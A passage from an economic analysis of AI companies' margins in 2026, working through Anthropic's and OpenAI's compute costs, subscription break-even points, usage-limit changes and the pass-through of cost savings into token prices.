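The ratio of Anthropic's revenue to its compute spending fell from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third. Anthropic attributed its lower margin mainly to the $5.0 billion it spent on short-term compute, which it said "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year contracts (filing quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It did not say how much more.

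The two ratios give a rough limit on the extra cost. At the second-quarter ratio, third-quarter revenue would have gone with a much smaller compute bill:

*$16.96 billion ÷ 2.08 = $8.15 billion*

*$9.86 billion − $8.15 billion = $1.71 billion*

If short-term prices explain the whole $1.71 billion, Anthropic paid $5.0 billion for capacity that would have cost $3.29 billion under long-term contracts, a premium of 52%. But Anthropic also cut its own prices, which lowered revenue by about $600 million, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Allowing for those cuts brings the premium down to about 40%. It would be smaller still if Anthropic also used more of its compute for training than in the previous quarter.

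Short-term compute matters most for the marginal standard, because a company that has filled its long-term capacity has to serve additional requests on more expensive short-term chips. If serving normally costs 15 cents per dollar of revenue, as Anthropic's first-half accounts imply, a 52% premium would raise that to 22 cents and leave a 78% margin. If serving used all the compute, it would cost 48 cents per dollar at the second quarter's rate, and the same premium would raise that to 73 cents. Additional requests would still bring in more than their compute cost, though requests on a much cheaper plan or from an unusually heavy user might not.

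The ratio of compute cost to revenue also depends heavily on timing. Anthropic's compute cost about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% of revenue a year later. Zinner says the prospectus attributes the improvement to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity Anthropic had committed to in advance. Committing in advance raises the margin when demand grows faster than the company expected, until it runs out of capacity and has to rent more at short notice. If demand falls short, the company still has to pay for the capacity it committed to.

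### Profit with and without stock pay and donations

Serving margins leave out most of the cost of running an AI company. Operating profit also subtracts training, salaries, marketing and other running costs. Anthropic reports both a standard operating profit and an adjusted one that does not subtract employees' pay in shares or charges for charitable donations.

**Anthropic's results in 2026, in billions of dollars**

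| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.73 | 11.56 | 16.96 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.39 | 5.56 | 9.86 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.67 | 0.97 | −0.57 |
| Same, without stock pay and donations | −0.58 | 2.20 | 2.54 |
| Adjusted margin | −12% | 19% | 15% |

The adjusted profits for the second and third quarters come from the rounded margins Nolan reports. The first-quarter results come from subtracting the second quarter from half-year totals, so they are approximate. On the standard measure, the second quarter was Anthropic's only profitable quarter of the last seven, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

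The third-quarter adjustments add up to about $3.1 billion. About $2.0 billion of that was for a programme that matches employees' donations, which leaves roughly $1.1 billion for stock pay. Someone judging prices can reasonably leave out the donations, which have nothing to do with the cost of providing Claude. But stock pay is a real cost of running the company, because Anthropic would probably have to pay its staff more cash if it gave them no shares. With the donations left out and stock pay counted as a cost, Anthropic made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion in the third quarter, or 8% of revenue.

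Anthropic's net result looks far worse. According to Sacra, it lost $23.3 billion in the third quarter, but $21.9 billion of that came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar financing. Holders can exchange the notes for shares, so the notes gain value as the company does, and accounting rules require Anthropic to record the increase as a loss. This loss uses no cash and doesn't change the cost of answering a request.

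Cash flow can mislead in the other direction, by making a company look more profitable than it is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable and cites the $3.9 billion of cash that its operations brought in during the first half. Over nine months, operations brought in $6.6 billion, yet Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion. Stock pay and donations, which use no cash, account for about $5.4 billion of the difference. The other $2.4 billion may have come from interest or from bills that Anthropic had not yet paid. Positive cash flow shows that Anthropic could pay its running costs in those months without new investment, but a company can have positive cash flow even when its prices don't cover its full costs.

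### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI had not published a prospectus by early December 2026, but press reports of its 2025 financial statement put revenue at $13.07 billion and total costs at about $34 billion. OpenAI therefore spent about $2.60 for each dollar it took in, a far larger loss relative to revenue than Anthropic's in 2026.

OpenAI's total spending includes training, salaries and marketing as well as serving. Serving would have lost money only if it cost more than $13.07 billion, or 38% of that total. The totals alone don't rule this out, so they limit the possible cost of serving much less tightly than Anthropic's separate figure for compute does.

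Leaked margins help narrow the range. The technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's gross margin fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025. A 33% margin would mean that delivering the service cost about $8.8 billion, or 26% of total costs. The Information also reported that OpenAI's "compute margin", the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users only, rose from 35% in January 2024 to about 70% in October 2025.

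Free use probably explains much of the gap between 33% and 70%. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by August 2026, according to Sacra, and most of them pay nothing. The two percentages are not fully comparable, because one covers a year and the other a month, and the gross margin may include costs other than compute. Still, they are consistent with a company that earns a good margin on paying customers and spends much of it on free users.

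Reports from later in 2026 cover OpenAI's revenue in more detail than its costs. In September, Axios reported that OpenAI was on track to exceed $40 billion in annualized revenue (a recent period's sales extended to a full year). Anthropic's comparable figure was $65 billion, before any adjustment for sales through cloud companies. Calculating either company's margin would also require its costs for the same period.

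### Zhipu and MiniMax

The Chinese AI companies Zhipu and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Their prospectuses give separate margins for different parts of each business.

**Gross margins in the two companies' prospectuses**

| Company and business | Period | Share of revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, models installed on customers' own systems | First half of 2025 | 85% | 59% |
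| Zhipu, cloud services | First half of 2025 | 15% | −0.4% |
| MiniMax, consumer apps | First nine months of 2025 | 71% | 5% |
| MiniMax, API and business services | First nine months of 2025 | 29% | 69% |

Zhipu's overall gross margin was 50%, but almost all of its gross profit came from software that customers ran on their own systems. Its cloud services, the part most like Anthropic's API, did not quite cover their costs. MiniMax, by contrast, had a much higher margin on its API business (69%) than overall (23%).

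An outsider who knew only the two overall margins would have concluded that Zhipu served its models more profitably than MiniMax did. The figures predate both companies' 2026 models, and both businesses were far smaller than Anthropic's, with MiniMax's revenue for the nine months at about $53 million. But they show that two companies selling API access in the same country at about the same time can have very different margins, so Anthropic's result is weak evidence about what other sellers earn.

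### How margins have changed since 2024

In 2024, Anthropic sold its service for much less than it cost to deliver. The Information reported a gross margin of −94%, which means Anthropic spent $1.94 on delivery for each dollar of sales. Parekh gives revenue of $386 million for the year, so delivery must have cost about $750 million.

The prospectus makes it possible to estimate the margin for the first half of 2025 as well. Kahn says that the cost of revenue rose 135% over the following year to reach $2.4 billion:

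*$2.4 billion ÷ 2.35 = $1.02 billion*

*1 − 1.02 ÷ 1.16 = 12%*

The $1.16 billion is Anthropic's revenue for that half-year.

**Anthropic's gross margin**

| Period | Gross margin | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | −94% | Press report |
| First half of 2025 | About 12% | Calculated from the prospectus figures |
| 2025 | About 40% | Press report |
| First half of 2026 | About 85% | Calculated from the prospectus figures |

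The press reports may use a different definition from the accounts, so the exact size of each step is uncertain. The comparison between the two half-years is more reliable. Revenue grew 14-fold while the cost of revenue grew 2.35-fold, so the cost per dollar of sales fell almost sixfold, from 88 cents to 15 cents. That is somewhat faster than the 4.6-fold yearly fall in the price of a given ability among the best open-weight models. Better chips and software, along with fuller use of capacity that Anthropic had already rented, could plausibly explain much of the drop. A change in how Anthropic classified its compute could also have contributed.

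OpenAI's compute margin on paying users doubled between January 2024 and October 2025, but its gross margin fell from 2024 to 2025. Muppidi notes in *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts* that both OpenAI and Anthropic had forecast higher gross margins. If the companies cannot predict their own margins well, outsiders should be cautious about any forecast that assumes a steady rise.

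### Does every query lose money?

Anthropic's revenue exceeded the cost of all its compute, including training, in each of the first three quarters of 2026, and the margin remains positive after deducting the cloud companies' share. The claim that AI companies lose money on every query reasonably described Anthropic's average sale in 2024, but it is wrong for 2026. Some customers can still cost more than they pay. Subscriptions brought in 21% of revenue over the nine months, according to Sacra, but the totals do not show how much compute subscribers used.

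In September 2026, before the accounts were public, the technology writer John Gruber also dismissed the idea that Anthropic was profitable. In *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, Gruber (2026) cited a net loss of $42 billion for 2025 and complained that the company had not defined its accounting methods. The net loss is poor evidence about prices, because it includes charges for convertible notes. Without those charges, the 2025 loss was $7.7 billion, according to The Information, as cited by Parekh. Gruber's complaint about accounting methods is stronger, because the 85% margin still depends on how Anthropic divides its compute between customers and research. But no way of dividing it makes serving customers unprofitable in 2026.

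The opposing claim, that serving is profitable and training causes the losses, fits OpenAI's reported figures for 2025 well. A 33% gross margin would have left about $4.3 billion to pay for roughly $25 billion of other costs. The claim fits Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 less well. Serving produced a gross profit of about $13.9 billion, which nearly covered research, salaries and all other costs. In the second quarter alone, gross profit covered all of these costs.

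Anthropic therefore met the serving standard comfortably in 2026 and came close to the training standard, which requires revenue to pay for the next model as well. OpenAI probably met the serving standard in 2025, though much less comfortably, and was far from meeting the training standard.

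## Working out whether a flat subscription pays

Anthropic's accounts show that serving customers was profitable on average in 2026. They do not show whether it was profitable to serve subscribers, who pay the same $20 or $200 a month however much of their allowance they use. An outsider can estimate this for a single plan with a formula:

*plan margin = 1 − (share of allowance used × API-equivalent value of the full allowance × serving cost per API dollar) ÷ plan price*

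The API-equivalent value is what the tokens in the full allowance would cost at API list prices. The serving cost per API dollar is what the provider spends to deliver tokens with a list price of $1. If the API earns a 75% margin at list prices, that cost is 25 cents.

Take a $200 plan whose full allowance would cost $8,000 through the API. A subscriber who uses 5% of it consumes $400 worth of tokens, which cost the provider $100:

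*1 − (0.05 × $8,000 × 0.25) ÷ $200 = 50%*

At 10% of the allowance, the cost reaches $200 and the margin falls to zero. The break-even share for any plan is:

*plan price ÷ (API-equivalent value × serving cost per API dollar)*

### SemiAnalysis' test of June 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic publish the prices of their plans but not how many tokens each one includes. In June 2026, SemiAnalysis bought every subscription from both companies to find out. It ran long coding tasks on each plan up to the weekly limit, then priced the tokens at API rates, according to Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'*. The usual rule of thumb had been that a $200 plan included about $2,000 of usage. Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* reports that SemiAnalysis found $8,000 a month for Claude Max 20x, Anthropic's $200 plan at the time, and about $14,000 for ChatGPT Pro 20x. The companies'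 $20 plans came to about $400 and $700, respectively.

**Share of the allowance at which each plan breaks even**

| Plan | Price | Full allowance at API prices | 50% API margin | 75% API margin | 85% API margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Pro | $20 | $400 | 10% | 20% | 33% |
| Claude Max 20x | $200 | $8,000 | 5% | 10% | 17% |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | $700 | 5.7% | 11.4% | 19% |
| ChatGPT Pro 20x | $200 | $14,000 | 2.9% | 5.7% | 9.5% |

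The $200 plans included 20 times the usage of the $20 plans for ten times the price, so they break even when subscribers use half as large a share of their allowance.

A subscriber who only chats will rarely reach these shares. At a 75% margin, Claude Pro breaks even when a subscriber uses $80 worth of tokens a month. At November's prices for Opus 5.5, $80 buys about 110 short questions a day at 2.4 cents each, and few people ask that many. The same $80 could instead buy 34 of the 2-million-token programming sessions described earlier, or little more than one a day, and a programmer with an agent can easily run two.

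The API margin is the least certain number in the formula. Anthropic's reported 85% margin for the first half of 2026 covers subscriptions and API sales together. Ignoring discounts also overstates the serving cost. If customers pay 20% less than list price on average and the company earns a 75% margin on what they pay, the serving cost is 20 cents per dollar of list price, not the 25 cents you would calculate without accounting for the discount.

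### What $14,000 of tokens costs OpenAI

The June test led to headlines such as TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000* (2026). The $14,000 is what a developer would have paid for the tokens, which includes OpenAI's margin. At a 75% margin, OpenAI would spend $3,500 to serve the full allowance and lose $3,300 on that subscriber. The loss would be $6,800 at a 50% margin and $1,900 at 85%. All three losses are less than half of $13,800, the difference between the developer price of the tokens and the price of the plan.

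OpenAI also doesn't lose $13,800 in sales, because hardly anyone who pays $200 for a month of heavy use would have paid $14,000 for it. Without the plan, most of these subscribers would have used far less or moved to a rival.

A loss of $3,300 on one subscriber is still large. At the same 75% margin, a ChatGPT Pro subscriber who uses 2% of the allowance costs OpenAI $70 and leaves $130 of the subscription fee. About 25 such subscribers cover the loss on one who uses the full allowance.

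### Light users and heavy users

Whether a plan pays therefore depends on how use varies among its subscribers. The table shows an invented plan with 100 subscribers, each paying $200, where serving one subscriber's full allowance costs $2,000. In the second case, five light users have become heavy users.

**Monthly cost of serving 100 subscribers**

| Type of subscriber | Share of allowance used | Cost per subscriber | Number, first case | Total cost | Number, second case | Total cost |
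|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 2% | $40 | 80 | $3,200 | 75 | $3,000 |
| Regular | 15% | $300 | 15 | $4,500 | 15 | $4,500 |
| Heavy | 80% | $1,600 | 5 | $8,000 | 10 | $16,000 |
| All | | | 100 | $15,700 | 100 | $23,500 |

In both cases, the plan brings in $20,000 and the typical subscriber uses 2% of the allowance, but the company's margin is 21.5% in the first and -17.5% in the second.

OpenAI and Anthropic have published only parts of this distribution. In July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits for its Pro and Max plans and estimated that they would affect less than 5% of subscribers. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes the notice, in which Anthropic also said that one person had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan." If that means $20,000 at API prices, and the margin on those prices is 75%, this person cost about $5,000 to serve. Covering the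 $4,800 loss would take 48 subscribers who each paid $100 more than they cost to serve.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users and that more than 35 million people a week used Work and Codex, its agents for office tasks and programming (Constantin, 2026, *‘A new renaissance of creativity’*). Agent users were about 3% of the total. But ChatGPT had only about 50 million paying consumers in February, so if most agent users subscribe, agents are common among paying users.

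Willison's own use falls near the break-even point for a $200 plan. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* (May 2026), he put it at about $1,000 a month with each company at API prices. Serving that use would cost the company $250 at a 75% margin and $150 at 85%, so it would lose $50 a month at the lower margin and make $50 at the higher one.

A flat fee also changes who subscribes and how much they use. Someone who needs $2,000 worth of tokens a month has far more reason to buy a $200 plan than someone who needs $20 worth. Subscribers then pay nothing extra for each task until they reach their limit. When Anthropic planned to remove its best model, Claude Fable 5, from subscriptions in the summer of 2026, many people lost sleep trying to use it as much as possible first, according to Willison (2026). SemiAnalysis talked to more than 50 corporate customers that summer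 and similarly found that employees with a limited token budget moved some of their tasks to Microsoft's Copilot, which their firms paid for by subscription.

Before agents, a subscriber's own time limited how much they could use an assistant, because a person can only type and read so fast. An agent can run all night, and a subscriber can start several at once. In its 2025 notice, Anthropic mentioned customers who ran Claude Code, its programming agent, around the clock.

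### What Anthropic's subscribers use on average

*Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* (Megalaa, Kan and Patel, SemiAnalysis, 2026) estimates that subscriptions bring in 10% of Anthropic's revenue but can take over 40% of the compute that serves customers. An outsider can use these two numbers to estimate the average subscriber's usage without knowing Anthropic's margin.

Set total revenue at 100. The API and other sales bring in 90 from 60% of the serving compute. At the same rate, the 40% that subscribers use would have brought in 60, but they paid 10:

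*90 × (40 ÷ 60) ÷ 10 = 6*

The average subscriber therefore uses about $6 worth of tokens for each dollar paid. In June, Claude Max 20x offered $40 worth per dollar and Claude Pro $20, so average use would be 15% of the Max allowance or 30% of the Pro allowance. At a 75% margin, both shares are above the break-even point, so either plan would lose money on that subscriber.

Anthropic's accounts put subscriptions at 21% of revenue over the first nine months of 2026, about twice SemiAnalysis' figure. SemiAnalysis may have left out some business plans, or subscriptions may have shrunk as a share of sales during the year. With 21%, the average subscriber uses only $2.50 worth per dollar paid:

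*79 × (40 ÷ 60) ÷ 21 ≈ 2.5*

The next table combines the two revenue shares with three readings of Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026. It assumes that subscriptions take exactly 40% of serving compute.

**Anthropic's average margin on subscriptions**

| Company-wide margin after serving | Subscriptions are 10% of revenue | Subscriptions are 21% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 85%, as Anthropic reports | 40% | 71% |
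| 72.5%, if half of all compute served customers | −10% | 48% |
| 45%, if all compute served customers | −120% | −5% |

The last column deserves more weight because the 21% comes from the company's accounts. It shows a loss only in the bottom row, and that row cannot be right because Anthropic also trains models. In the middle row, subscriptions would have had to use 76% of the serving compute to lose money. Anthropic's subscriptions therefore probably covered their serving cost on average, even though the company lost money on its heaviest users.

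A company may still want to cut the usage allowance of a profitable plan. Megalaa and colleagues estimate that subscriptions lower Anthropic's revenue per megawatt of computing capacity by about $36 million. Combined with their estimates that subscriptions bring in 10% of revenue and use 40% of capacity, this implies about $108 million per megawatt from other sales and $18 million from subscriptions. When every chip is busy, each subscriber uses capacity the company could have sold to a developer for six times as much. Anthropic was short of capacity in the summer of 2026, so it had a reason to limit subscribers' usage even if they were profitable.

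### Limits, credits and metered billing

A weekly limit mainly affects the heaviest users. In the invented example, halving the allowance would cap the cost of serving any subscriber at $1,000, and nine out of ten subscribers would notice no change. With ten heavy users, the total cost would fall from $23,500 to $17,500, turning the loss into a 12.5% margin. A limit also caps the company's loss on any one subscriber. Before Anthropic introduced weekly limits, a single $200 subscriber could use tens of thousands of dollars' worth of tokens. With the allowance SemiAnalysis measured in June 2026, the most Anthropic could lose on one subscriber was $1,800, assuming a 75% margin.

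Limits on how much a subscriber can use in five hours spread use over the day, so a company needs fewer chips for the busiest hours. *Bad news* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI removed these limits from Work and Codex after releasing GPT-5.6, then restored them on August 25, 2026, for Plus subscribers but not for the more expensive Pro plans. OpenAI said restoring them would help it manage its computing resources and keep weekly allowances generous.

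Anthropic has also limited which software can draw on a subscription. Some people connected their Claude plans to outside agent programs such as OpenClaw, which can use tokens much faster than a person. In May 2026, Anthropic gave subscribers a separate monthly credit for these programs, so their usage no longer counted against the main allowance, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). OpenAI used the change to court Anthropic's heavy users, though they may be the least profitable customers to have on a flat plan.

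Another remedy is to leave the best model out of the plan and charge extra for it. Anthropic intended to do this with Fable 5 because it was unsure it had enough compute. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol offered similar ability, and Anthropic postponed the removal more than once (Willison, 2026). From July 20, 2026, Max and Team Premium subscribers could spend up to half of their allowance on Fable 5. Subscribers to the cheaper Pro and Team Standard plans had to buy it with credits, and received $100 worth to start with.

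OpenAI offers large organisations token-based billing, so the customer, not OpenAI, bears the cost of heavy use. Each customer sets a monthly budget in dollars and a limit for each employee, according to *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*. Palazzolo reports in *Rising AI Costs Are Becoming a Problem For Even Investors* that one venture capital fund gave five employees Claude accounts with this kind of billing, and the cost rose to more than $1,000 a day per account. Over 21 working days, $1,000 a day comes to $21,000 per employee, more than twice the value of the usage a $200 Claude plan could supply in June.

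Firms responded by setting their own budgets, which SemiAnalysis found ranged from $250 to tens of thousands of dollars a month. It also found that companies were switching to cheaper default models and turning off premium options. Metered billing protects the seller's margin on each token but gives customers a reason to buy fewer tokens.

### OpenAI's halved allowance

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would halve the amount of Work and Codex use included in its $200 plan without changing the price, and introduced a $500 plan. New subscribers received the smaller allowance immediately, while existing subscribers could keep the old one through October 29.

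Halving the allowance for the same $200 fee in effect doubled the price of each unit of use. At June's values, the fee had bought up to $14,000 worth of tokens at API prices, which works out to 1.4 cents per dollar's worth. With half the allowance, it buys up to $7,000 worth, or 2.9 cents per dollar's worth, and the plan's break-even share rises from 5.7% to 11.4%.

The effect of this rise would have depended on how much of the old allowance a subscriber used. Someone who used 30% could have continued as before. Someone who used 80% would have had to stop at 50%, getting 37.5% less for the same money, equivalent to a 60% price increase. To do as much work as before, that person would have needed to buy credits or move to the $500 plan.

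OpenAI said the smaller allowance reflected its "increasingly efficient models." If a new model uses half as many tokens for a task, a subscriber with half the allowance can do the same work at the same price per task. OpenAI would then have kept the whole saving, whereas with the old allowance a $200 subscriber could have done twice as much work. Subscribers who used the new models for longer tasks would have reached the limit sooner.

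After complaints, OpenAI cancelled the cut on October 29. It restored the full allowance for new $200 subscribers and doubled the allowances of its $100 and $500 plans and Business Premium, according to McNeal (2026), in *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*. Existing $200 subscribers therefore never had their allowance cut, and the price per unit of allowance on the $100 plan fell by half. The $20 Plus plan did not change. OpenAI used to advertise 5 times the usage of Plus for $100 and 20 times for $200. If those ratios still applied before the doubling, the $100 plan now has 10 times the usage of Plus for 5 times the price, and Plus subscribers pay twice as much per unit as Pro subscribers.

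Other changes to allowances are harder to see. On November 25, OpenAI emailed subscribers to say that Codex had been deducting too little from their allowances for some requests to GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. It had corrected the error, so the same work now used up more of the allowance. Gupta (2026) reports in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box* that the email gave no figures. Anyone who had planned their work around the first week of those models in effect faced a price rise of unknown size.

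In December, OpenAI began combining the allowances for ChatGPT and Codex on its Plus, Pro and Business plans. Previously, subscribers could use up their Codex allowance and still ask ChatGPT difficult questions, because ChatGPT counted messages separately. Both now draw on one allowance measured in tokens, except for quick "Instant" chats (Keverenge, 2026, *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users*). OpenAI predicts in *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits* that most users will not have to wait for a reset more often than before. This could be true even if the few who used both allowances fully now get much less for the same price. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of the new allowance, so an outsider would have to measure it again.

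### The October retest

Megalaa and colleagues used a more detailed method for SemiAnalysis' second test, published on October 5. Subscribers see only a meter that runs from 0 to 100% for each five-hour and seven-day period. The team sent requests made up almost entirely of one type of token, such as output, and recorded how far the meter moved. As an invented example, if 10 million output tokens moved the weekly meter by 5%, the full weekly allowance would be 200 million output tokens, worth $4,000 at $20 per million. Repeating this for each model and type of token shows how quickly any mixture of work uses up the allowance.

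The results showed that a plan has no single API-equivalent value. The rates at which models and token types use up the allowance differ from their relative API prices, so the same $200 can buy very different amounts depending on the work. For a $200 plan used with agents, Claude Opus 5.5 offered about five times the API-equivalent value of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Parekh reports. In June, OpenAI's plan had offered 1.75 times as much as Anthropic's. The ratio between them therefore changed almost ninefold in four months:

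*5 × 1.75 = 8.75*

If SemiAnalysis tested the OpenAI allowance after it was halved, that cut explains a factor of two. The remaining factor of 4.4 must come from the choice of models, other changes to the limits, and changes in API prices. If nothing else has changed since, OpenAI's reversal of the cut on October 29 would have reduced the gap to a factor of about 2.5.

A subscription's API-equivalent value depends on API prices as well as on how much work the subscription allows. When GPT-6.2 Astra replaced GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cut the price of a million tokens from $10 to $8 for fresh input, from $50 to $40 for output and from $1 to 40 cents for cached input, according to Willison (2026). The programming session of 2 million tokens would have cost $6.72 at the old prices and costs $4.66 at the new ones. An allowance that covers the same number of sessions is therefore worth 31% less in API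 dollars, though the subscriber can do just as much work.

The plan margin does not change either. If the tokens cost OpenAI the same to serve, a 31% fall in API-equivalent value raises the serving cost per API dollar by 45%, and the two changes cancel out:

*0.69 × 1.45 ≈ 1*

An estimate goes wrong if it combines an allowance valued at June's prices with a margin measured at November's. It also goes out of date quickly, because companies change their limits with promotions and new models. Megalaa and colleagues note that companies can also change limits silently, by altering how fast each model uses up the allowance. Competition restrains them to some extent. Megalaa and colleagues say that OpenAI's habit of resetting its users' limits early won it goodwill and forced Anthropic to withdraw several planned cuts.

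### Free users and advertising

In February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, and 50 million of them, or about 5.6%, were consumer subscribers. Each subscriber therefore had to help support about 17 free users.

OpenAI does not publish what a free user costs, but the gap between its 33% gross margin for 2025 and its 70% margin on paying users that October allows a rough estimate. If free use explains the whole gap, it cost:

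*(0.70 − 0.33) × $13.07 billion ≈ $4.8 billion*

That is about 47 cents a month for each of 850 million people. The estimate is too low if OpenAI had far fewer free users for most of 2025, and too high if the two margins also differ for other reasons. It is at least plausible, because if GPT-6.2 Sol's list prices include a 75% margin, 47 cents a month would cover the cost of about five short questions a day.

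If consumer subscriptions had to cover this alone, each subscriber would have to contribute:

*17 × $0.47 ≈ $8 a month*

A $20 plan would then need a 40% margin to support the free users. For ChatGPT Plus with the June allowance, the break-even share would fall from 11.4% to 6.9%.

Advertising could replace some of that contribution. OpenAI does not publish its advertising revenue per user. If advertisers paid one cent per advertisement shown, a free user would have to see 47 a month to cover the cost. OpenAI would earn less in countries where advertisers pay less, although answering a question costs about the same everywhere.

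OpenAI expects advertising to change its paid plans too. At the start of 2026, it forecast that subscribers to Go, its $8 plan with advertisements, would rise 36-fold during the year to 112 million, while Plus subscribers would fall 80% to about 9 million, The Information reports. The forecast implies that OpenAI started with about 3 million Go and 45 million Plus subscribers, who together paid roughly $920 million a month. If every Go subscriber paid $8, the new monthly total would be $1.08 billion. If they all paid $5, roughly the price in countries such as India, it would be $740 million, and advertising would have to bring in about $1.60 a month per Go subscriber to make up the difference.

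The remaining Plus subscribers would probably cost more to serve, because people who use little of their allowance lose least by moving to Go. Imagine that the 45 million Plus subscribers used 5% of their allowance on average, and that the 36 million who left had used 3%. The remaining 9 million would then average 13%:

*(45 × 5% − 36 × 3%) ÷ 9 = 13%*

That is above the 11.4% break-even share at a 75% margin. Plus would become unprofitable even if no subscriber used it more than before. OpenAI would then have to lower the plan's allowance, raise its price, or accept a loss.

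### Companies that resell model access

Some companies sell subscriptions to software that runs on other firms' models, such as Cursor, a program for writing code. These resellers collect a flat fee and pay the model's developer by the token. The same formula applies, but a reseller's cost per API dollar is a dollar, or perhaps 80 cents with a discount. Without a discount, a reseller that matched Claude Pro's $400 allowance for $20 would break even at 5% of the allowance, compared with 20% for Anthropic at a 75% margin.

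The table shows how many 2-million-token programming sessions a $20 plan can include if the seller keeps $4 and spends the other $16 on tokens.

**Programming sessions that $16 a month can pay for**

| Seller and model | Cost per session | Sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, serving Opus 5.5 at a 75% margin | $0.58 | 27 |
| Reseller paying list price for Opus 5.5 | $2.33 | 7 |
| Reseller with a 20% discount on Opus 5.5 | $1.86 | 9 |
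| Reseller paying DeepSeek's off-peak price for V4 Pro | $0.27 | 59 |

Each additional session costs a reseller that pays list price about four times what it costs Anthropic to run the same model, so Anthropic can include about four times as many sessions. The reseller can compete by offering better software, or cut its costs by moving work to a cheaper model. The last row holds only if DeepSeek V4 Pro needs as many tokens as Opus 5.5 and does the work well enough, and neither is certain.

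A change in API prices also affects a reseller's costs but not the model developer's. When OpenAI cut its prices with GPT-6.2 Astra, a reseller paying list price saved 31% on the same session. A reseller can benefit from cheaper chips or better software only once the developer passes on the savings. Until then, the developer can use them to offer its own subscribers a larger allowance.

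## Testing whether price cuts follow cost declines

Customers who pay by the token depend, as resellers do, on the seller to pass on its savings. Economists call the fraction of a change in cost that shows up in the price pass-through:

*pass-through = change in price ÷ change in cost*

If a million tokens become $1 cheaper to serve and the price falls by 60 cents, pass-through is 60%. Pass-through compares changes in dollars because percentages can mislead. If a company charges $10 for tokens that cost it $2 to serve, and then halves that cost, a 10% price cut passes on the whole saving.

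### What theory predicts

When many companies sell the same thing and can all expand, competition pushes the price down to cost and pass-through is 100%. A company without rivals keeps part of the saving. Suppose customers buy 10 − *p* units at a price of *p* dollars, and each unit costs *c* dollars to supply. A monopolist's profit is (*p* − *c*)(10 − *p*), which is highest at:

*p = (10 + c) ÷ 2*

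A $1 fall in cost therefore lowers the price by 50 cents. With *n* equal rivals that each decide how much to sell, the price is (10 + *nc*) ÷ (*n* + 1), so pass-through rises toward 100% as *n* grows.

These results depend on how demand responds to price. According to Baraldi and Rojas, a monopolist passes on at most half of a cost change when demand is a straight line, as above, but more than the full change when demand has a constant elasticity. In that case, the most profitable price is *c* × *ε* ÷ (*ε* − 1). With an elasticity *ε* of 1.5, the price is three times the cost, so a one-dollar drop in cost lowers the price by three dollars.

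**What happens to the price when cost falls from $2 to $1**

| Market | Old price | New price | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many sellers with spare capacity | $2.00 | $1.00 | 100% |
| Five rivals, straight-line demand | $3.33 | $2.50 | 83% |
| One seller, straight-line demand | $6.00 | $5.50 | 50% |
| One seller, constant elasticity of 1.5 | $6.00 | $3.00 | 300% |
| Many sellers who can supply only 3 units | $7.00 | $7.00 | 0% |

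In the last row, customers want more than sellers can supply, and the price has to reach $7 before demand falls to three units. Cheaper electricity would not change that price. *Demand for LLMs* (2025), an early analysis of the market for language models, suggests that limited capacity may also stop any one provider from capturing the whole market.

But a chip shortage limits pass-through less than the table implies, because much of the fall in serving costs comes from software. If new software halves the chip time per token, the same chips can supply six units instead of three. The price then falls by $3, from $7 to $4, which is three times the $1 cost saving.

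The size of a price cut also depends on how many companies' costs fall. Every company benefits from a better Nvidia chip, but a lab that improves its own software may be the only one with lower costs. If one of the five rivals in the table saved $1 per unit, the market price would fall by only 17 cents. The consultancy RBB Economics concludes that more competition usually raises the pass-through of industry-wide costs, but that a wide range of rates is possible even under monopoly or perfect competition. An observed rate therefore does not show how competitive a market is.

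### Why pass-through is hard to measure

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish their serving costs, so an outsider can see only the top half of the fraction.

Hosts also rarely change the price of a model already on sale, as Zhu found. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) followed prices on the model marketplace OpenRouter. In any given week, a host had a 1.8% chance of changing a closed model's price, or about one change every 56 weeks. For open-weight models, the chance was 5.5%, or about one change every 18 weeks.

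Few models stay popular for 56 weeks. None of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had been released by February 2025. Companies mostly pass on savings, if at all, through the price of the next model. That model also has different abilities, needs a different amount of computing, and may earn a different margin, so we can't tell from its price alone how much each change contributed.

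### The same model at a new price

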